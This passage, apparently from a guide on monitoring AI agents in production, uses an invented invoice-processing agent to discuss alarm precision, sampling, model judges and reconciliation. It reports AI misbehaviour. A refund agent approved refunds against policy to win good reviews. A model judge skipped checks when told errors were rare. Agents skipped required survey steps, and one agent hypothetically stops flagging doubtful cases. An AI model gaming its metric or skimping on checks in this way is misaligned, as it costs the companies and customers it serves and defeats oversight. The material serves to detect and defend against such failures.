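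A precision of 15% is quite respectable when the alarms are used to rank invoices for checking. If the clerk checked 35 invoices a day at random, they would find a mishandled one about every three days. By checking the 35 that raised alarms, they would find about five a day. At three minutes per invoice, checking 35 takes an hour and three quarters, compared with 30 hours for all 600.

Requiring two signals to agree can remove many false alarms. If two monitors with these rates made their mistakes independently, both would flag about five mishandled invoices a day and only one or two correct ones. In practice, their mistakes are rarely independent. A 20-page invoice raises the number of steps, the cost and the number of repeated calls together, so three alarms about it may tell a reviewer no more than one. A missing order lookup and an unusually high cost would make a better pair, because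 they are less likely to have the same cause.

The daily number of alarms is informative even when individual alarms are unreliable. If a bad update caused the agent to mishandle 10% of invoices in a way the monitor can detect, the monitor would raise 54 true and 27 false alarms a day. The total of 81 is far above the usual 35, and staff could see the increase without investigating any invoices.

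### Seven failure modes from production

Traces can still miss failures that matter. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, by independent researcher Mukund Pandey (2026), describes seven types of failure that standard metrics largely overlook, based on observations from systems that handle around a billion events a day. The paper compares five kinds of metric. ROUGE and BERTScore measure how closely a text resembles a reference answer, accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and AgentBench and MT-Bench are benchmarks. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for the invoice illustration.

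| Failure mode | Metrics that detect it in part | Equivalent in invoice processing |
|---|---|---|
| An early error carries through later steps | Accuracy, AgentBench | The agent confuses two suppliers with similar names |
| A tool passes off old or incomplete data as complete | None | The order database returns last week's price |
| Outputs narrow to a few patterns | None | Nearly every invoice goes to the same account |
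| The same request gets different decisions in different channels | MT-Bench | The agent pays an emailed invoice but rejects the uploaded copy |
| A correct decision has a wrong explanation | None | The agent's note gives a false reason for a correct payment |
| The system takes shortcuts under heavy load | Accuracy | The agent skips order lookups at month-end |
| The system meets a substitute goal instead of the real one | None | Fewer cases reach the clerk because the agent stops flagging doubtful ones |

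Pandey concludes that no standard metric detects more than two of the seven. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the table records Pandey's judgement, not measurements. Accuracy detects two, but only partially or after a delay. A benchmark run before release also can't be expected to detect a database that starts returning old prices months later. Some of the examples come from recommendation and risk-scoring systems, which resemble an invoice agent only loosely.

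The experiments don't settle the matter either, because they cover four of the seven modes and use artificial traces, although Pandey elsewhere refers to public benchmark datasets. In one experiment, Pandey held accuracy at 0.86 to 0.88 while reducing the variety of outputs from 20 categories to three, then reported that accuracy had not revealed the change. Bajaj later cited these figures as "empirical data", but the citation adds no independent support, and Pandey was also the second annotator for Bajaj's study.

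Pandey proposes a monitor that flags a step when its confidence is low but later steps accept its result anyway. The monitor would probably have missed one of the incidents that inspired it, because the first step chose a near-duplicate of the right client with high confidence. The later steps fetched the wrong client's profile and applied the risk rules to it correctly. Every step passed its own checks, and the error took several days to find. The monitor did flag a simulated version of the incident, but in that version the first step had a confidence of only 0.31.

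The incidents are more useful than the scores. In one incident, a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out occasionally, and the system filled the gaps with stored or default values. No failures appeared in the logs. People found the problem only when they compared the times of slow responses with the times of wrong approvals. The company in the illustration could similarly check whether the clerk finds more mistakes on invoices with slow order lookups.

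### When a normal trace hides a wrong result

Some failures leave nothing unusual in a trace. An agent that misreads the pre-tax total still takes its usual steps, and if a mail rule diverts an invoice, there is no trace to inspect.

A trace also can't show that the source document is wrong. If a supplier charges for goods that never arrived, or a fraudster sends a convincing invoice with a different bank account, the agent can read the invoice accurately and every step in the trace can be correct. To find the error, somebody has to compare the invoice with other records, such as a delivery note or the bank details already on file.

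Finally, "success" in a trace means only that a tool reported success at that moment. In the invented trace, the payment software accepted the request at 10:42:25. A software fault might then leave the payment out of the evening batch, or the bank might reject it the next day. The trace would already be complete by then, so it would still show a successful payment call even if the supplier never received the money.

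## How much do people and models catch by reading the agent's output?

In the invoice illustration, the agent can misread an amount and still leave a normal trace, but a clerk or a second language model can catch the error by comparing the original invoice with the agent's output before the daily batch goes out. The benefit depends on how much of the output they read and how many of the errors in that part they notice.

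### Approving every case

The company could require a clerk to approve every payment. But the clerk would have only one minute per invoice, and a proper check takes about three, so the clerk would have to skip most of it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

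*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote rules for an agent in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 left the decision until the agent asked. Under this design, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

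Experience may partly compensate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting helps little with an invoice agent, because it works in the background while the clerk isn't watching.

### Checking a random sample

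A random sample takes far less time. Suppose the clerk in the illustration checks 12 invoices a day, which takes 36 minutes, and spots 80% of the errors in them. If 5% of invoices are wrong, each check has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of finding an error. The chance of finding at least one in a day is:

1 − (1 − 0.04)^12 ≈ 39%

On average, the clerk needs 1/0.39, or about 2.6 working days, to find the first one. The table repeats the calculation for rarer errors.

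| Share of invoices wrong | Wrong invoices per day | Chance of finding one in a day | Average wait | Wrong invoices in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 39% | 2.6 days | About 78 |
| 1% | 6 | 9% | 11 days | About 65 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 1% | About 104 days | About 63 |

The last column barely changes because the clerk finds about one wrong invoice in 63, however common errors are. The twelve checks cover 2% of the day's invoices, and the clerk notices 80% of the errors in the invoices checked. A rare error takes much longer to find but also does its damage more slowly. Sampling is a reasonable way to notice a problem that affects many invoices, but a poor way to find individual bad ones. To find half of the wrong invoices, the clerk would have to check 375 invoices a day.

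A small sample without errors also doesn't show that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, applies the standard statistical rule that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below q takes about 3/q checks without an error. To show that fewer than 1% of invoices are wrong, the clerk would need about 300 clean checks, or 25 working days. The rule assumes that the checker finds every error. A clerk who spots 80% of errors would need about 375 clean checks, or 31 working days.

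### Choosing which invoices to check

The clerk can find errors sooner by checking the invoices most likely to be wrong, such as those with new bank details or unusually large amounts. Suppose a tenth of the invoices contain half the errors. If 0.1% of all invoices are wrong and the clerk takes all 12 checks from that tenth, the average wait falls from about 104 working days to 21.

But the clerk then never sees the other half of the errors. A long-standing supplier that redesigns its invoice, as in the example of the total before tax, would probably fall outside the group. The company also can't estimate how common errors are overall from a targeted sample, so it needs some random checks as well.

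*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for US food benefits, with AI flagging doubtful cases. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only the flagged cases, compared with 25 if ordinary reviews continued too. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. Continuing ordinary reviews helped because they can find errors in cases the AI didn't flag. That reason applies generally, though the figures depend on the simulation's assumptions.

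The clerk can also save time by checking only some fields. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a model that extracted data from ultrasound reports was right for 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers, but only 77.3% of categories and 80.0% of text fields. The study recommends automatic checks for dates and numbers, and human checks for categories and text, on a screen that links each value to its source text. On an invoice, the account code and tax category would probably need a human check more than the date would.

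### How many errors reviewers miss

The clerk may spot fewer than the assumed 80% of errors, because people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when they are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes these misses mainly to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

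Additional reviewers don't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, and majority votes missed even more. If three independent people are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. A company could avoid this by rechecking any invoice that even one reviewer questions, but this would produce more false alarms.

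Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Only 20% of the images to be labelled were cancerous, but some participants practised throughout on a separate set in which half were cancerous. They missed fewer cancerous cells than people whose practice set was also 20% cancerous, but raised more false alarms. This result may not apply to invoices, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* points out that rarity can also make people too ready to report a target, depending on the feedback they get.

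In experiments, people also miss many errors in AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked a model's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At that catch rate, the clerk in the illustration would take 4.3 days instead of 2.6 to find an error that affects 5% of invoices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

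The same review describes it as plausible that fluent writing makes errors harder to spot, but found no study that had tested this directly. The mammogram result shows that people deferred to a supposed AI system when it suggested a category, without any fluent text.

Human review can still be very effective. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed a procedure that a model had invented. But errors were common in the speech recognition notes, and the physicians in the second study were preparing notes they would have to finalise. Checking other people's invoices, nearly all of them correct, is much duller work.

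Reviewing gets duller as the agent improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* quotes researchers who argue that the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which recruiters with better AI support spent less effort on each résumé and did worse than recruiters with poorer support. People also tire. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), accuracy in judging news texts declined after about 30 items, which is one reason to prefer 12 careful checks a day to 100 quick ones.

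### What a second model catches

A model judge is a language model that assesses an agent's work. It can read every invoice, so its value depends on how many errors it recognises. Wu cites earlier research in which strong judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. But choosing the answer people prefer is different from checking whether an amount is correct, and when errors are rare, agreement is as misleading a measure as accuracy.

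Tests on extracted data are closer to the invoice case. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a second model received the document and the first model's values. Its corrected values were correct in 80.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% for the originals, so about one in five was still wrong.

A judge can also give false evidence. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from published studies. The model confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved 40 cells that had been moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers for them. These two tests used older models than those available in late 2026, but the clerk should still not take a page reference as proof that the judge checked anything.

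Lijo tested a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short financial briefs with nine figures each. The model could look up the original figures one at a time, and its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and a much larger one for each missed error. Of the 40 briefs, 30% contained one wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

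The model could recognise the errors, since it made the correction in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed one. But it checked less, which was sensible given the costs and the incorrect error rate in its instructions. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

This is one small experiment with one model, but the precaution takes little effort. The company in the illustration shouldn't tell the judge that the agent is reliable, and should use ordinary code to make sure the judge compares every important field with the original. Instructions to verify also help, though perhaps not enough. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), such instructions raised the share of manuscript errors that two older models detected from 12.1% to 22.2%.

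### Errors that the agent and the judge share

Using several models helps if they miss different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the benefit of pooling is probably smaller than it looks.

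*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in models that check clinical notes. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including different wording and several votes per note, but none made the judge good enough at detecting omissions in a single note. They cite a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of errors planted in AI-drafted messages, but did about as well on omissions as on other errors.

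An agent extracting data from an invoice might omit a discount printed on the second page. A judge that checks each extracted value against the document could approve them all and still miss the omission. A few lines of code that compare the sum of the items with the total would catch it, if the agent had copied the total correctly.

The agent and the judge may also read the same faulty source. Suppose 30 of the day's 600 invoices are wrong, and in half of these the text-recognition software has misread a digit. A judge that reads the same recognised text can't detect those 15 errors. If it catches 80% of the others, it finds 12 of the 30, so its recall is 40% instead of 80%. Giving the judge the original image would let it check for misread digits, but switching to another company's model would not.

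### Wu's attempt to automate the reader

The program in the follow-up study of October 2026, which Wu calls an observer, reads the personal assistant's output once a day in two stages:

1. Five fixed rules search for patterns from past incidents. They look for error codes in the text, weak sources presented with great certainty, exact phrases from earlier fabrications, unsupported claims that two things are essentially the same, and filler or headings without content.
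2. If a rule fires, a model judge reads the text and must quote its evidence word for word. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text. If none remain, the text counts as clean.

The second stage prevents the judge from inventing evidence, although a genuine quotation can still support a wrong verdict.

Wu first tested the five rules without the judge. They caught 6 of 6 known patterns and raised no false alarms on 4 clean texts, but they caught 0 of 4 new patterns, such as an invented conference acceptance. The perfect score on known patterns is unsurprising because Wu had derived the rules from past incidents. With only 4 clean texts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

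The observer could fully detect only three of the 24 labelled incidents, and partly detect another five. The other 16 left no faulty text to read.

Wu then ran the observer on the live system. On an early run, one rule misfired on a star rating that about ten sources legitimately share, and Wu corrected the rule the same day. For the next 26 days the observer ran without affecting scores or alerts, and no rule fired. Wu had set the conditions for switching it on before looking at these results, and chose the method of analysis before the next stage. The observer then ran with its alerts on for a planned 14 days, 12 of which counted, and produced no verdicts.

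### Why no alarms means no precision

Precision is the share of alarms that are true, so with no alarms it is 0/0, which is undefined. Reporting it as 100% because no alarm was false, or as 0% because none was true, would be equally arbitrary. Wu had promised in advance to publish such a result as undefined.

The 12 days don't give a figure for recall either. Wu knew of no failure within the observer's scope in that time, so the empty record doesn't show whether the observer can catch failures. The judge runs only when a rule fires, and none did, so its performance in live use remains unknown.

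By 5 October, the observer had run for another 56 days without issuing a verdict. Yet in August, Wu had found two faults by reading the nightly analysis. Some sources had the wrong reliability labels, and nearly all the citations came from a single month. The lack of verdicts was therefore at least partly due to the observer failing to detect faults.

The observer itself had ten silent failures. For five days, it scanned only three disabled jobs because it looked for a file in the wrong place. In another case, a model read the first 2,000 characters of an intact text and reported that the text had been cut off. The observer's tests added invented failures to its live records for about two months. When Wu switched on the alerts, the program added its verdicts too late to affect the daily score.

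The observer caught none of the ten failures during ordinary operation. Wu takes these failures as evidence that a judge inherits the weaknesses of the system it judges. That is true of the one involving supposedly cut-off text, but most of the others were ordinary software faults that any monitor could have.

### Dividing the reading between people and programs

An automated judge can read far more invoices than a clerk can. If 30 of the day's 600 invoices are wrong and the judge catches half of them, it finds 15 a day before the payments go out. The clerk, checking 12 invoices a day at random, finds about one every two days. If the judge also flags 5% of the correct invoices, the clerk has about 44 flagged invoices to read each day, which takes a little over two hours.

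But this comparison assumes that the judge can recognise the error. If it can't, it will never find one, however many invoices it reads, while the clerk still has a 39% chance each day. People had found roughly 70% of Wu's original incidents, and they kept finding new kinds after the observer was running. Lijo's experiment also shows that a model may skip the checking, even though it doesn't tire.

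It therefore makes sense to have programs search every item for known errors and to have people spend some time reading without a checklist. Wu still holds the weekly 30-minute session, which covers unnecessary alerts, late deliveries, the amount of useful information and the quality of replies. Because the observer now searches for known patterns, Wu concentrates on unfamiliar ones. At the invoice company, an experienced bookkeeper could spend the half hour reading a few suppliers' accounts as the suppliers would see them.

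Each discovery can then become an automatic check. Wu added a sixth rule to catch the wrong reliability labels on the day of the discovery. If the bookkeeper noticed that the agent had paid one supplier only the net amount, the company could add a rule that compares every payment with the net amount plus tax and, from the next morning, run it on all 600 invoices.

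## How can an organisation check that the work was really done?

A clerk or a model judge can spot a misread amount by reading the agent's output, but the output shows only what the agent intended to do. Somebody has to check the ledger and the bank records to find out whether the entry exists and the supplier received the money.

The agent's closing message is weak evidence because the model writes it from the text of the session. If the agent skipped a step, that text may contain nothing that contradicts a message such as "invoice posted, payment queued". A success code is better evidence because another program produced it, but it often means only that the program accepted the request. *Troubleshooting Salesforce integrations*, a manual from the customer survey company Medallia, describes requests that succeed but then fail a later validation, for instance because an employee's profile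 is incomplete, so no survey goes out. According to Medallia's *How to troubleshoot missing interactions*, a request whose "do_not_send" field is set to "true" also generates no survey, even when everything works as designed.

### Following one invoice to the bank

Suppose the invoice that the agent began to process at 10:42 in the invented trace is for €1,200. A minute after the agent posts it, a small program outside the agent looks it up in the ledger by supplier and invoice number, and checks that there is exactly one entry, with the amount and currency that the agent sent. The program waits a minute because a database may briefly show its old state after a change. If it finds no entry, it looks again a few minutes later and raises an alarm if the entry is still missing. It shouldn't post the invoice again, because the missing entry may still appear and the company would then have two.

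Reading back can't find an invoice that the agent never tried to post, because nothing prompts the program to look for it. For that, the company needs reconciliation, which compares two independent records of the same work. One record is the mail server's log of incoming attachments. The other covers everything that can happen to an invoice afterwards:

waiting in the morning + received = queued for payment + rejected + waiting in the evening

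If 18 invoices were waiting in the morning and 600 arrived, the company has to account for 618. If 579 are in the payment queue, 9 have been rejected and 24 are waiting for the clerk, only 612 are accounted for and 6 are missing.

The totals can match even if the agent loses one invoice and queues another twice. The program therefore has to compare the records invoice by invoice, so each attachment needs an identifier that stays with it from arrival to the ledger. The waiting list also needs an age limit, because the totals still match when an invoice stays on the list and nobody ever opens it.

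The source of the log affects what the comparison can reveal. If the mail server records messages before applying its sorting rules, the comparison will expose a rule that diverts one supplier's invoices to another folder. A log of the folder that the agent reads would not include those invoices, so the comparison would not show that the agent had missed them.

The next check looks for duplicates. An exact search for the same supplier and invoice number finds invoices the agent has processed twice. But suppliers sometimes resend invoices, and the text-recognition software may read a zero as the letter O in one copy. A looser search for the same supplier and amount finds such pairs but also flags the rent every month. Limiting the looser search to the past 20 days excludes monthly charges but misses a copy that arrives with a reminder after 30 days. Double payments after a time-out are easier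 to prevent. The agent sends the invoice's identifier with each payment request, and the payment software refuses a second request with the same identifier.

Finally, on the next working day, a program matches every payment in the batch with a line in the bank's own record, by amount, receiving account and reference. This check finds payments that the batch left out or the bank rejected. Payments to a closed account may come back days later, so the program has to keep checking for returned payments.

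| Check | Records compared | Earliest result | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back | Agent's request and ledger | Minutes | An invoice the agent never tried to post |
| Matching invoices | Mail log and ledger, payment queue, rejections and waiting list | About an hour, if run hourly | A wrong amount |
| Duplicate search | New invoice and earlier ones | Before the daily batch | A late copy with a misread number |
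| Bank record | Payment batch and bank statement | Next working day | A payment to a fraudster's account |

The €1,200 invoice could pass all four checks and still be underpaid. If the agent reads the amount before tax, the request, the ledger entry, the payment and the bank statement all show €1,000. Reconciliation exposes a wrong amount only if one record comes from somebody who knows the right amount, in this case the supplier. Many suppliers send their customers a monthly statement of unpaid invoices, and this supplier's statement would show €200 outstanding. The company could ask its largest suppliers for such statements and compare them with its ledger automatically.

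### Why the second record must not come from the agent

Accountants dealt with this problem in human employees long before AI agents existed. An employee who both pays suppliers and keeps the books can hide a theft or a mistake by writing an entry that matches the payment. Companies therefore try to have one person approve payments, another record them, and a third compare the books with the bank statement, which is valuable because nobody in the accounts department wrote it. Accountants call this segregation of duties.

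The agent in the illustration reads the invoice, matches it, queues the payment and writes the ledger entry, jobs that a careful company would divide. If it also kept the list of invoices received, an invoice it overlooked would be missing from both the list and the ledger, so comparing them would not reveal the omission.

Comparing two records catches more missed invoices when the records are independent. If the agent overlooks 1% of invoices and the mail log misses 0.1% for unrelated reasons, both miss the same invoice once in 100,000, or about once every 167 working days at 600 invoices a day. If the agent supplies both records, the comparison misses about six invoices a day.

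Records can look more independent than they are. A report may come straight from the ledger but include only invoices that the agent marked as complete. A second agent may check the bank statement against a list of payments that the first agent supplied. The company should find out which program writes each record and whether the agent's login can change it.

The program that compares the records should only read them. The personal assistant described earlier had a daily audit that also corrected the differences it found. A bug made the audit add the same duplicate entry to the job schedule three times, so Wu made it a rule that an audit never changes anything. An invoice checker that tried to correct a missing payment could easily pay a supplier twice.

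A checker must also be able to distinguish an empty result from a denial of access. Security software blocked Wu's diagnostic tools, and their empty results passed for normal. Wu then changed the tools to record a denial of access as a separate result. Without that distinction, a checker at the invoice company that had lost permission to read the list of unmatched invoices might report every evening that there were none.

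### A job that never ran, a false status and 13 silent hours

Wu wrote a new daily analysis, tested it, entered it in the register of jobs and installed it. It never ran, because the last step, adding a line to the computer's schedule, depended on somebody remembering it. Three small bugs hid the omission. A check before release looked for only one of two possible warnings. The program that edits the schedule did not detect when the computer rejected a change, so it reported success. And a job that never starts writes no log, so there were no errors to find.

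Wu's remedy was to compare the register with the schedule the computer actually uses. A program may start to synchronise the two automatically, separately from the audit, only after a week without differences. In the invoice illustration, the equivalent is to check that the evening payment batch exists. An alarm that counts failed payments will not go off if the batch never runs, because there will be no failed payments to count.

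The job that produced a weekly review of leftover headings did run, and it left a status file. One entry in the file was supposed to show whether a model had written the review, but the program set it to "true" every time, so a monitor that read the file would have found a success every week. Wu could have compared the file with the model provider's usage record, which the job could not write to. During a nine-hour outage, a restart script also reported success without testing whether the service worked.

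Wu received no replies for 13 hours because a component removed them before delivery. A program comparing messages received with replies generated would have found one reply for each message and no fault. Only a count at the receiving end, such as the number of non-empty messages that reached the phone, would have shown zero. For the same reason, the invoice company should count payments at the bank, not in the agent's queue.

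### The surveys that Vivint's agent didn't send

One larger organisation, the US smart-home company Vivint, runs its customer-service agent on Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce. According to Salesforce, the agent launched for select customers in June 2025 and handles troubleshooting, payments, appointments and shipments.

The Information later reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The report started an argument about whether Salesforce had lost faith in the models. *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, a commentary defending the company, concedes that Vivint found customer surveys weren't going out despite clear instructions. It adds that customers found that models skipped steps when given more than eight instructions.

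This account is second-hand, so it is better evidence that the failure happened than of what caused it. But a writer defending Salesforce had little reason to invent the failure, and Salesforce's own statements are consistent with it. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports that Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, mentioned the models' tendency to ignore specific instructions. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the models can reason less consistently as workflows get more complex. Salesforce engineers describe a related problem in testing, where an agent might show a customer a form in one conversation but not in another.

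Skipped surveys are hard to detect from the replies alone. Suppose the agent should send a survey after each of 1,000 closed cases, and 20% of customers who receive one answer it. If the agent skips 30% of the surveys, the company gets 140 replies instead of 200, which looks as though customers have become less willing to answer. The average score may stay the same, or could even rise if the agent tends to skip the survey after long, difficult conversations.

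Ordinary agent monitoring would probably not detect skipped surveys. Salesforce's *Agentforce Studio's New Health Monitoring Tool Aims to Catch 'Silent Failures'* announces a dashboard that tracks errors, response times and handovers to people in five-minute intervals. An agent that ends a conversation without sending the survey causes no error or handover, and may finish slightly sooner. Comparing the number of closed cases in the case database with the number of surveys in the survey supplier's log would expose the gap.

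Salesforce denies that it has lost confidence in language models. Its solution is to let the model hold the conversation while fixed program logic carries out the steps that must happen every time. That is sensible for a survey, since sending one after each closed case requires no judgement. The count is still needed, because the survey company can drop a request after accepting it.

### Business results arrive late

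Reconciliation shows that a payment went out, but only the workflow's results show whether it served its purpose. Few companies seem to measure these results well. Talkdesk's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can* (2026) reports that only 5% of organisations in a survey of more than 250 managers could quantify AI's effect on business outcomes. Talkdesk sells software for measuring this effect, so it has an interest in a low figure.

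The table gives rough delays for the invoice illustration, assuming that suppliers allow 30 days for payment.

| Result | Delay after the mistake | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases passed to the clerk | Minutes | New suppliers, a stricter rule for doubtful cases |
| Reversals by staff | Hours to weeks | How carefully staff check, month-end closing |
| Reopened cases | Days to weeks | Follow-up questions, early closing of cases |
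| Complaints | Two to six weeks | Number of invoices, ease of complaining |
| Refunds of overpayments | Weeks to months | Returned goods, price disputes |

The number of cases passed to people is the fastest of these signals, but it can change while the agent stays the same. From 1 January 2027, businesses will have to try to connect California customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company that starts to offer this will probably see more handovers that month. Customers' attitudes also affect the number. In a poll of 1,001 US adults for the agent vendor Parloa, more than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot, according to Tangermann's *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (2026).

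A low handover rate can also be a bad sign. Small (2026) argues in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* that companies which count deflected customers as a success end up trapping people in loops. If the invoice agent stopped recognising doubtful cases, it would hand fewer invoices to the clerk, even if just as many were doubtful.

Reversals by staff are more specific, because somebody has reviewed a case and decided that the agent was wrong. But staff find more errors when they check more cases. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* describes a survey for the communications company Sinch in which 74% of respondents had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. The figure was 81% among those who said their safeguards were fully mature. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which is plausible, though organisations with riskier agents may also build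 more safeguards. Either way, the invoice company should record how many invoices staff checked as well as how many they corrected.

Complaints reflect harm that somebody outside has noticed, but their number varies by chance. If the invented company normally gets ten a week and a fault adds three, the total of 13 is weak evidence of a fault, because chance alone would produce 13 or more in about one week in five. After four such weeks the total is 52 instead of 40, and chance alone would produce 52 or more only about 4% of the time. The company therefore needs about a month of complaints to be fairly sure there is a fault, in addition to the weeks before the first complaint caused by the fault arrives.

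The number of complaints also depends on how much work the agents do. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026) reports that complaints mentioning AI or automation to the Better Business Bureau, a North American non-profit that collects consumer complaints, rose 51%, from 22,351 in 2023 to 33,809 in 2025. Companies also used much more AI in 2025, so the increase doesn't show that the average agent got worse. Complaints per thousand invoices are a better measure than total complaints, provided the company divides by the number of invoices from a few weeks earlier, when the mistakes would have occurred.

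The channel that delivers the results can fail too. In January 2026, satisfaction surveys from the customer-service platform Kustomer may have failed to go out for more than a day, according to Pingoru's *[Satisfaction Surveys] CSATs may not send for voice, email and sms channels* (2026), a copy of the supplier's status notices. A lack of bad reviews is reassuring only if customers were able to submit reviews during that time.

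### A refund agent with good reviews

A result can also improve because the work has got worse. An IBM executive told CNBC about a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. According to Știrile ProTV's summary of the CNBC report, the agent had learned that these refunds brought positive reviews and was optimising for reviews instead of following the policy.

The summary omits the name of the company that used the agent, the number of refunds, how anyone found out, and how the reviews influenced the agent. A language model in use doesn't normally learn from customers' reactions, so somebody had probably connected the reviews to the agent, through its stored notes or further training. The story is weak evidence of how often this happens.

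In an invented shop, 1,000 customers a month ask for a refund, and the policy entitles 600 of them to one. Of the customers who get a refund, 90% are satisfied, compared with 30% of those who don't. If the shop follows its policy, overall satisfaction is 66%. An agent that approves 900 requests, including all 600 valid ones, raises satisfaction to 84% but gives away 300 refunds the shop didn't owe. A manager who saw only the satisfaction score would conclude that the agent had improved.

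Cost figures can mislead in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising its customer service and that the result was lower quality. Pairing each measure with another that would get worse if the agent took a shortcut helps. For example, satisfaction can be paired with the share of requests refunded, and cost per case with reopened cases. The shop would then have seen refunds rise from 60% to 90% of requests in the month its reviews improved. It could also have checked each refund against the purchase date and conditions in its order system, a check that doesn't depend on how anyone felt about the decision.

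The invoice agent could produce the same pattern by paying every doubtful invoice in full. Suppliers would complain less and the clerk would have fewer cases, but the company would pay for goods it had never ordered. Those payments would match the bank statement, so the company would have to check them against its purchase orders and delivery notes to find the loss.

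## Who should receive the alarms, and who checks that monitoring still works?

In the invoice illustration, a fall in incoming invoices shows up at the mailbox, a new model version in the agent's logs and a missing payment on the bank statement. Different people look after these places, and many of them can't repair what they find. For example, a network engineer can't tell whether an invoice was for €1,000 or €1,200, and a clerk can't renew an expired login. Somebody at the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list this among the field's unsettled questions.

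### What each party can see

Four parties share responsibility for the agent in the illustration. The table calls the company's technology suppliers "vendors" to distinguish them from the suppliers who send invoices.

| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts department, which owns the process | Orders, complaints, whether an amount is right | Mail rules, error logs, model versions |
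| IT team | Mailbox, logins, connections, error rates | Whether the right supplier got the right amount |
| Vendors of the ledger, text recognition and cloud platform | Faults in their own product, often across many customers | What the company does with the results |
| Developer of the model or agent | New versions, server faults, complaints from many customers | The company's orders, ledger and payments |

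The vendors and the developer depend on the company for much of what they know. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and passes on what it learns. Even the record of a single task may be split between several places. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. Several parties hold the data about what those agents do, and they don't share it.

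The accounts department is probably the best owner for the monitoring as a whole, because nobody else in the company can tell whether a payment was correct. But accounts staff can't maintain the monitoring programs, so the company could name the accounts manager as the person responsible for the results and a specific IT engineer as the person responsible for keeping the monitors running.

Under30CEO, a business website, suggests keeping a page with each agent's name, owner, purpose and last review date, and pausing any agent that has no owner. An agent that handles 600 invoices a day is harder to pause than one that drafts social-media posts, so the company should assign it an owner before switching it on.

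### Two surveys by companies that sell monitoring

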